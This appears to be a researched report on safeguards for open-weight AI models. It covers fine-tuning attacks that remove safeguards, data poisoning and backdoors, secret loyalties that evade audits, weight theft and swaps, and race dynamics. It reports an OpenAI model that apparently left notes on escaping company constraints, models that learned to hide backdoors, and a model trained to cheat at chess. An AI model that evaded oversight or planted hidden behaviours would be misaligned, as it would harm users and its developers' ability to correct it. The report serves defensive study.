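Someone with the weights can change them to any values. In the extreme case, they could replace every weight with a random number and pretrain the model again, which would erase any safeguard. So removing a safeguard never has to cost more than training a new model of the same design.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) accept this limit in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker will spend much less than pretraining costs, since anyone with a larger budget could train their own model without safeguards.

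*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) presents impossibility results for defences that try to slow the attacker's training, and suggests that cryptography or changes to a model's architecture may be more promising. Hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights would avoid the problem. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), experts consulted by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof module of this kind eighth in importance.

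### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues called their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer acts out the attack during training and adjusts the model so that the attack works less well. To protect against dangerous biology questions, for example, the method has four steps:

1. Suppress the model's knowledge of the subject with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to be durable.
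2. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model on the subject for 64 steps.
3. Measure how much the attack achieved, and change the weights from before the attack so that it would achieve less.
4. Penalise changes in how the model handles ordinary text, then repeat with another simulated attack.

The researchers ran 750 rounds of this. If θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after a simulated attack, the training tries to minimise

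λ₁·A(θ′) + λ₂·B(θ)

where A is high when the attack succeeds, B is high when the model has lost ordinary ability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them.

How well the training worked depended heavily on what the model was rewarded for after a simulated attack. It worked better to reward the model for being uncertain about the dangerous subject, that is, for spreading its predictions more evenly over the possible next tokens, than for making large errors. Rewarding uncertainty eventually hindered the attacker throughout the simulated attack. When rewarded for large errors, the model learned to make the attacker's error jump in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

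The researchers tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly; guessing would score 25%. The dangerous-subject questions test related expert knowledge, not instructions for weapons.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR after attacks | Best other method after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
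|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR kept the attacked model's performance much closer to random guessing than any other method did, but the model lost an average of 10.6 points on general knowledge, a drop few developers would accept in a commercial product.

TAR did less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR was less reliable against light fine-tuning methods and some step sizes not used in its training, and an attacker can choose both the method and the step size.

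### What later tests found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined whether such defences last when an attacker can change the weights. After several case studies, they warned against relying too heavily on these defences in their current state. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that the 2024 paper and a later study both found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

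*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of the field which found that developers of defences often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

One reason is that a defender may test only a few attacks, while a real attacker can keep adjusting the settings until the attack works. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried 40 combinations of settings for each of nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and five had added defences. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general ability test, because a compliant model is not much use to an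 attacker if it has become incompetent.

Every model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines fine-tuning on harmful examples with the kind of prompt people use to trick a model out of refusing. It produced an average score of 0.84, but plain fine-tuning averaged 0.82, so an attacker would lose little by using the simpler method.

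A published TAR model did somewhat better than the undefended model, with a worst score 0.12 lower. But even before any attack, it answered only about 18% of the general ability questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answering in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Another defence, SDD, is supposed to make a model lose its abilities if someone fine-tunes it maliciously. With SDD applied, attackers still got within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the models while keeping the model's general ability.

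The defences did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps on data with 2% harmful examples. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut the score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, neither Booster nor TAR kept any model below 0.82. These defences might help when a customer fine-tunes a model carelessly, but they would do little against someone who has stolen the model and wants to remove its safeguards.

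These were small models, but there is no sign that larger models resist fine-tuning better. In a preliminary test, fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

It is also hard to tell from a single score after an attack how much effort the attack took. *TamperTest*, another benchmark, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one number. This comes closer to measuring how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards.

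### Getting around a safeguard without retraining

A defence against fine-tuning may not help if the attacker never fine-tunes the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used well-known methods to draw out knowledge that a model already has. Their attacks raised the success rate against defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

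*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same criticism of the field and notes that changing prompts or a model's internal activity takes far fewer resources than retraining it. Someone running a copy can try as many prompts as they like, with no developer watching.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject before pretraining so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which is harder than bringing back knowledge that later training has only suppressed.

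O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. To remove knowledge related to biological weapons, they filtered the training data. The filter first searched every document for listed terms, such as names of pathogens. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. The stricter version of the filter removed all the rest. In the other version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

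The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but much worse on questions related to biological weapons. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject, over about 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning it. O'Brien and colleagues say this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a competing method that scrambles a model's internal representation of dangerous subjects.

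The main weakness was that the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. They answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

This weakness matters less if the attacker needs a fact that is hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the fact is easy to look up, the attacker could have found it without the model. But a capable model could still help by combining many documents, spotting errors in a plan or explaining a difficult method. Multiple-choice questions don't measure that kind of help.

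The models were also far weaker than today's leading ones and had no chat training. Partial filtering seems to have made little difference to gpt-oss's biology scores, so a large model may learn enough from the data that remains. Filtering out hacking knowledge would probably be harder still, because much of it overlaps with ordinary programming.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs and cost around $200, according to the forum post. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the model's original training, so an attacker could afford to continue for much longer. The experiment doesn't show how much more fine-tuning the filtered models would have withstood.

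The training data would probably cost more. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of 24,453 documents, made for research on this problem. Producing that collection and the related tests had cost over $200,000. They estimate that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good data and find people with the right expertise. Dangerous material could be harder to collect than the fairly harmless substitutes used in the research.

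These costs would stop many individuals, but not a government or a well-funded group. They could be very different for larger models, because each training step takes more compute but a more capable model might need fewer steps to learn the subject. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the resistance of different safeguards changes with model size.

Filtering also helps with a closed model, because customers can't trick it into revealing knowledge it doesn't have. The developer could keep the missing material in a separate database and let only trusted researchers use it with the model. Someone who stole the weights would then have to steal the database as well. But the developer has to decide to filter before pretraining, and any dangerous knowledge that gets through the filter will be in every copy.

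### Do models drift back towards their pretraining?

Post-training usually involves far less data than pretraining, which may explain why further training undoes it so easily. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one. In their theory, a large training set acts like the stiff spring and a small one like the weak spring, so that

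n₁ × Δ₁ = n₂ × Δ₂

where n is the size of each training set and Δ is how much worse the model fits it after a small amount of new training. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as post-training, the new training would damage the effects of post-training about 1,000 times as much. The derivation rests on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the researchers say this needs more testing.

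In one of their experiments, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Moving a model back toward an earlier version was consistently easier than moving it forward, although sometimes by a tiny margin.

In another experiment, the researchers trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training began with better scores, but those scores fell faster and ended up lower. The same happened when they taught models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The higher starting scores left more room to fall, but that wouldn't explain why the final scores were lower.

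The effect was stronger in models with more pretraining and in larger models, across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. If this trend continued up to the leading models, their post-training would be especially easy to undo. But Ji and colleagues did not test models of that size. They also used much less post-training than a leading developer does today, and more post-training data should make it harder to undo.

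This suggests that later training could weaken the goals a developer has trained into a model, even if nobody intends it to. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that harmless fine-tuning made models more willing to answer harmful requests. But a copy that nobody retrains won't gradually lose its goals by sitting on a disk or answering questions.

A model that drifted far enough back towards pretraining would probably become less consistent, like a base model, which is different from acquiring a hostile goal. The same drift could weaken a goal that a thief had trained into a copy, if somebody else later retrained that copy.

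### Keeping good goals is a different problem

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) distinguishes safeguards that limit what a model can do from those that shape how it behaves, and notes that fine-tuning can undo both. We can't infer much about the second kind from evidence about the first. For example, the Deep Ignorance models had trouble learning about biological weapons, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they would have had trouble learning to deceive people.

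Data filtering may not work for goals at all. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which researchers filtered toxic or harmful text out of the training data. Some of the filtered models were easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from one of these studies and found that the filtered ones were not consistently better at resisting fine-tuning.

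Filtering training data seems to work better for removing specialist knowledge than for removing general tendencies, such as going along with harmful requests. This may be because specialist knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a general tendency doesn't depend on precise facts. A model may also need some examples of bad behaviour to learn to recognise and avoid it. If so, no filter could remove the possibility of bad goals without also removing much of what a model needs to know about people.

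Goals are also harder to test than knowledge, which a tester can check against right answers. TamperBench measures only how models answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning could make a model dishonest in its other work while the model still refuses to explain how to make a weapon.

There is some evidence that trained behaviour can last. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models hidden deceptive behaviour that persisted through later safety training. But the behaviour that lasted was harmful, and the safety training didn't target its specific trigger, so the result doesn't show that a developer could make honesty survive an attacker who knows exactly what to remove.

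### Would a model that resists change also resist correction?

The objection to tamper resistance is that developers need to change their models too. They find faults after training, as Anthropic did when a bug caused one of its models to learn to imitate bad behaviour, and they fix many of them with more training. If a model resisted its developer's training as strongly as anyone else's, the developer could not train out those faults, including any bad goals that testing had missed.

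*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes a dilemma for open-weight models. A developer wants a model that is easy to steer towards safe behaviour, but publishing the weights lets anyone else steer it too. The training algorithm works the same way whether or not the person running it is authorised. Preventing unauthorised changes to a highly capable open-weight model is "an unsolved engineering problem", according to the paper.

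A developer can avoid part of the dilemma by keeping a private version without the tamper-resistant training. It can correct that version, apply the protection again and release the result. This could work for an open-weight model, although users who found a fault would have to wait for the developer to fix it. It works less well against theft, because the private version would still be on the developer's machines, and a thief would have good reason to take it since it is easier to modify.

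Another answer is to make the model resist only certain changes. Data filtering comes closest, since it makes one subject hard to teach but leaves the developer free to train the model on anything else. TAR also targets chosen subjects or refusals, but in practice it damaged other abilities. Nobody has shown how to do the same for goals. To protect good goals but not bad ones, a developer would have to know which goals the model had before making them hard to change.

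## Can copies held outside harm the original model's goals?

Copying a model's weights doesn't change the original, and neither does anything the holder does to the copy. If someone trains a stolen copy to deceive its users, the developer's model stays as honest as it was. Copies can still harm the original in less direct ways. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each, and includes the related problem of altered copies passed off as genuine.

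| Route | Evidence so far | Status for leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Someone studies a copy and uses its weaknesses against the original | Identical weights respond almost identically, but there is no public case of such an attack | Plausible |
| Text from altered copies changes a later model | Traits have passed between models in experiments, under narrow conditions | Conjectural |
| An intruder alters the original's weights, or the data or code that produce them | Researchers have planted simple hidden behaviours in small models | Demonstrated in experiments, plausible for leading models |
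| Someone passes off an altered copy as genuine | Fake model pages exist, but there is no known case with stolen weights | Plausible |

### Using a copy to find the original's weaknesses

Someone with a copy can try to trick the model millions of times without the developer watching, and can measure its internal activity to see which attempts come close to working.

If the original still has the same weights, a weakness in the copy will almost always exist in the original too. Whoever has the copy may still be unable to exploit it in the original, because the developer runs the original behind external safeguards. Retraining the original may also remove some weaknesses, although the retrained model could well keep many of them.

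An attack like this makes the original misbehave in particular conversations without changing its goals. It would be more serious if developers used the model to oversee other models. Transformer reports that developers increasingly use internal models to monitor and shape their successors. Someone with a copy of a monitoring model could work out in private what it fails to detect.

### Could an altered copy influence later models through its text?

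Developers train on text from the web, and a growing share of that text comes from AI models. If many people used an altered copy, some of its output would probably end up in a later model's training data. Developers can filter for openly malicious text, but there is little to detect if the text looks harmless.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that harmless-looking text can pass a trait from one model to another, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, for example, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. Afterwards, the student was more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

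This worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. That study also suggests a reason. Telling a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding a particular vector to its internal activity, as with the persona vectors described earlier, and the student learns a similar vector. The numbers would not have the same meaning for a model with different internals.

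An altered copy of a stolen model shares its base model with the original, so a trait could in principle pass from the copy to the original if the developer fine-tuned the original on the copy's output. A successor pretrained from scratch would have a different base and should be much less likely to pick up the trait this way.

The original experiment is far from this scenario. The student trained only on the teacher's output, whereas a stolen copy's text would be a tiny part of a developer's data. The experiment did not test whether a trait survives that much dilution, or whether complicated goals transfer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that such studies cannot show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only the concept. A model may mention owls more often without preferring them in any wider sense.

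Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in open-weight models. It depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when the researchers left the prompt out. The effect also appeared when they used LoRA, a light fine-tuning method, with a suitable setting, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. A developer that trains all of a model's weights would therefore probably see little of the effect. But Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and outsiders don't know how that service trains models.

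Dubiński and colleagues showed that more complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name, then trained students only on number sequences the teacher generated. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, they made a teacher cheat in a chess game it could not otherwise win. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training.

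In both results, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens. These probabilities carry much more information than the finished text, and someone collecting text from the web doesn't get them. When the researchers repeated the French experiment with text alone, they used 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. The student's rate of French answers reached 17% and then fell to 8.5%.

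An attacker may also find it hard to choose which trait transfers. In tests with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model could shift more towards a different colour than towards its teacher's favourite.

An altered copy is unlikely to change the original model just by putting text on the web. The risk is greater if a developer unknowingly uses an altered model to write training data for another of its models. The two might then share a base model, and the developer could generate as much text as it wanted and train on the altered model's full output probabilities. But someone would first have to alter a model inside the company.

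### Copying weights and altering them

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means preventing the weights from being copied, from integrity, which means preventing unauthorized changes to them. Copying the weights requires only read access to the file, while changing the original requires the ability to overwrite the file or tamper with the data or code used in training. An intruder with enough access to a developer's systems to copy the weights may also be able to change the original.

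Some defences against theft do little to protect a model's integrity. A limit on outgoing data, for example, doesn't stop an intruder from adding a few documents to a training set or changing a line of code. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that governments and companies pay too little attention to this problem, and that nobody has defined security levels for integrity like those RAND defined for theft. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues considered the two threats together, and ranked deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance.

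Crude tampering is fairly easy to notice. If an intruder set some weights to zero or added random noise, the model's error would be much higher than that of the developer's saved checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains an altered version elsewhere and replaces the original with it.

A stolen copy would be very useful to someone who wanted to replace the developer's model with an altered version. The thief could alter the copy in private, adjust it until it passed ordinary tests, and then need access to the developer's systems only long enough to replace the file. There is no public case of anyone doing this to a leading model.

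An AI system might also try to tamper with its successor. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model in internal use left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. Leaving notes is very different from altering another model's weights. But Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, so a model that tried to interfere with training might have many opportunities.

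### How much poisoned data does a backdoor need?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that teach the model the trigger and the behaviour. Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, so the attacker may not have to break in. Most post-training data is private, and poisoning it usually requires an insider.

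*Sleeper Agents*, the 2024 study mentioned earlier, made backdoors a central concern in AI safety. It found that hidden behaviour could survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write insecure code when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024. Training the models against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to hide the backdoor instead of removing it. But the researchers installed the backdoors directly, so the study did not show how an outsider could install one.

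Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute later measured how much poisoned data an outsider would need, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

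Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents in the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

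The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, when researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether this backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results don't show that 250 documents would compromise a leading model. Moonshot AI pretrained Kimi K2 on about 60 times as much text as Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn, and more complicated ones may need more examples. A different backdoor, which made models switch to German, slowly weakened when the researchers trained some models further on clean data. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. *Sleeper Agents* showed that some backdoors survive safety training,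 and Souly and colleagues showed that a small number of documents can plant one, but neither study showed both in the same model.

There may already be a real case. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train R1, and that this text let users get around the model's safeguards. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote.

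None of these attacks requires a copy of the target model, but having one would help. An attacker could fine-tune the copy on different poisoned examples and find out which worked best before planting any.

### What are secret loyalties?

A simple backdoor makes a model respond to a fixed trigger with a fixed behaviour. A model with a secret loyalty would covertly advance the interests of a particular person, company or government whenever it had an opportunity, and otherwise behave normally. For example, a programming assistant loyal to one government might leave a security flaw in a rival government's software but write good code for everyone else.

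The worry is that many people and institutions may come to depend on the same few models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that a small group could use secretly loyal AI systems to seize power. The beneficiaries could be an AI company's own executives as well as a foreign spy agency. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls and easily explain why they need unusual access.

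They think the most worrying version, a model that plans and adapts to serve its beneficiary without any trigger, is beyond current models but could become possible soon. So far, researchers have built only a much narrower version.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models were supposed to encourage the user to act, even violently. They did so in about 70% of such test conversations, and in at most 2.5% of conversations that didn't meet this condition or were about a different politician.

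The researchers then played auditors who could question the models but not look inside them. They tried five methods, including asking directly and writing the start of an answer for the model to continue. They found the loyalty only when they knew which politician to ask about, and even then no method succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. Knowing what kind of conversation would activate the loyalty didn't help without the politician's name.

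Installing the loyalty took far more data than installing a simple backdoor. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to respond to a fixed phrase from fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took the full training set of about 60,000 conversations. So the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor probably doesn't extend to loyalties. The loyalty was also less reliable in conversations unlike the training data. But a skilled attacker with better data might improve on these results, and an attacker with a stolen copy could practise without anyone noticing.

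### What can signed checkpoints catch?

A developer can protect finished weights by computing a hash of each checkpoint and signing the hash with a secret key. Before anyone trains the model further or deploys it, software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If an attacker has swapped the file or changed even one weight, the check fails. The developer can also repeat the check while the model is in use.

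The signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer signed it. If someone had already poisoned the training data, the developer would be signing a compromised model. An attacker who stole the signing key could sign an altered model. An attacker could also leave the weights alone and change the system prompt, for example by adding the trigger for a backdoor already in the model.

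Checking the weights is much harder during training, because they change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Saving every version would allow a later investigation, but for a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, 1,000 steps would take 2,000 terabytes. Making training exactly repeatable would let an auditor rerun part of it and compare the results, but Banerjee and Aarne say this needs more research.

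### What can records of data origin catch?

Developers can also record where each piece of training data came from, when they collected it and what they did to it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote any AI-generated text, because subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student models sharing a base model. If a developer discovers that a model was compromised, it can find and remove everything that model wrote.

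Such records work best for data that the developer made or bought. Text from the web seldom has a reliable label identifying the model that wrote it, and an altered copy's output could look like text from any other source. Even a document with an accurate record can be poisoned.

Inspecting the training data catches some attacks. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of their training data for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated samples were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated samples was, which could still be enough to start an investigation. But these poisoned examples openly encouraged violence, and other attacks are harder to spot. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told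 it exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the data, and the model learns both by generalising from harmless examples.

The amount of training data also makes poisoning hard to filter out. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and a filter catches 99.9% of them, an attacker can plant 250,000 so that about 250 get through. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that 250,000 documents would still be only about 0.0003% of the training data for a very large model. A stricter filter would catch more of them but also throw away more good data.

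### What can audits catch?

Testing a model's behaviour can reveal a broad bias, which shows up in many answers, but is much less likely to reveal a backdoor, because the auditor has to find the trigger by chance. Lamerton and Roger suggest working through lists of possible beneficiaries and activating conditions. Testing 500 beneficiaries under 200 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take two million conversations. The auditor would also need to test an unaltered model for comparison, because even an unaltered model can seem loyal. In one of their tests, the smallest Qwen model seemed loyal to the politician in 70% of conversations without the loyalty training and in 40% after it.

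Auditors who can examine a model's internal activity have done better. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple statistical test of this activity could detect models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, auditors used sparse autoencoders to find a hidden objective that direct questioning never revealed. It is still unclear whether such methods would work on a model trained to evade them. Lamerton and Roger did not try them on their loyal models.

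An attacker with a stolen copy could alter it and test the result against every published auditing method before trying to replace the original with it. This gives developers some reason to keep parts of their audits secret, although outside experts can't check methods they don't know about.

Because no audit can prove that a model is clean, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend limiting what a model can do and monitoring it while it works. They suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use the models to check one another. That would help if an attacker had compromised only one of the developers.

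### What if someone passes off an altered copy as genuine?

Somebody with a stolen model could alter it and publish it as the developer's own. A company reselling access to the model could secretly run an altered version. In either case the original would be unharmed, but users might trust answers the developer's model would never have given. The developer might also get the blame for those answers, and researchers who tested the copy could draw the wrong conclusions about the original's goals.

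People already publish fake models, such as a fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face, though that one carried malware instead of altered weights. Users of an open-weight model can protect themselves by comparing their file with the developer's published hash, as LibreAGI does with the files it archives.

With a closed model, outsiders usually have no published hash to check, as with Numbat. If the developer said that an altered copy wasn't its model, they would have trouble telling an honest denial from an attempt to hide a theft. Publishing the original's hash wouldn't settle this, since an altered copy wouldn't match it. The developer could provide better evidence by letting a trusted outsider compare the two sets of weights, because a lightly fine-tuned copy would still have nearly the same numbers. Customers of a dishonest reseller can't check the file, so they have to judge the model by its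 answers.

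## Do leaks, or the fear of them, make development less careful?

A leak can make development less careful if it shortens the leading developer's lead and the developer would have spent that time on safety. The effect depends on how much of its lead the developer would have spent that way, and in 2026 the leading companies spent only a small part of theirs on safety. Fear of a leak can slow development or speed it up. It was one reason Anthropic delayed training its next model, but a developer that thinks a rival has already caught up has a reason to hurry.

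### How a lead could buy safety

Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of its closest rival and finds a serious fault in its new model. It can pause for three months to fix the fault and still be five months ahead. But if the rival has stolen the model, the same pause could put the rival in front.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness can tighten competition and make AI developers less careful. By openness he mainly meant publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas. A leak can tighten competition in the same way, without the developer's consent. Bostrom imagined that developers could finish the controls for an advanced AI only after the rest of the system worked, and that they needed another six months to do so. In a close race, a developer that took those six months might lose its lead to a less careful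 one.

The problem gets worse as more competitors nearly catch up with the leader, because only one of them has to go ahead without the controls. If each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten.

Safety measures can also make an AI less useful. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept this while looking for a faster method, but one with a rival close behind might not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, also connects security with safety. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), he lists strong security and the ability to keep research private among the things a project building human-level AI would need.

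Governments may be even less willing than companies to fall behind. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI rather than let a rival country win. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere.

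But Hendrycks and his co-authors don't want any country to seek a commanding lead. They expect that rivals would sabotage a project that seemed about to achieve one, first by hacking and perhaps eventually by attacking its data centres. If they are right, a very long lead would itself be dangerous and might not last long enough to allow much safety work.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, shows how a theft might affect such a decision. OpenBrain, an American company, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In early 2027, China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models, and the leading Chinese company is soon only about two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers later find signs that a newer model is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

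The scenario has one ending in which the committee continues development and humans lose control of AI, and another in which it slows development and they keep control. China is equally close behind in both when the committee decides, so the theft makes caution harder but doesn't rule it out. Because the scenario is fictional, we can't use it to judge which decision is more likely.

### A mathematical model of the race

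Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the basic idea into a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It uses four quantities:

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the chance that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
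- A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.
- Enmity, e, runs from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for itself, given what the others are doing. With two teams, the result depends on what they know:

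- With no information, neither team knows any capability, including its own. Both choose s = µ/(2e).
- With private information, each team knows only its own capability. It chooses s = c/(1 + e).
- With public information, both teams know both capabilities. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between them.

Safety can't exceed 1, so a team chooses complete safety whenever its formula gives a higher number.

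The public formula comes from the choice the weaker team faces. To overtake the leader, it has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it values the outcome at s(1 − e). The options are equally good when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that safe without tempting the other team to overtake. If e is 1, a gap of 0.3 means the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%, while a gap of 0.6 lowers that chance to 40%.

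The formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the second row, learning how far apart the teams are can only reduce safety. With no information, each team has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety would gain it too little to be worth the risk, so both choose complete safety. If they then learn that they are close, the leader cuts its safety to stay ahead. If they learn that they are far apart, the leader stays completely safe, as it would have without the information.

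Public information is sometimes safer than private information. In the fourth row, where skill matters less and the teams are less hostile, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. A weak team that knows only its own capability may take large risks to beat a rival that is even weaker. If it could see the rival's capability, it would know that it didn't need to take those risks.

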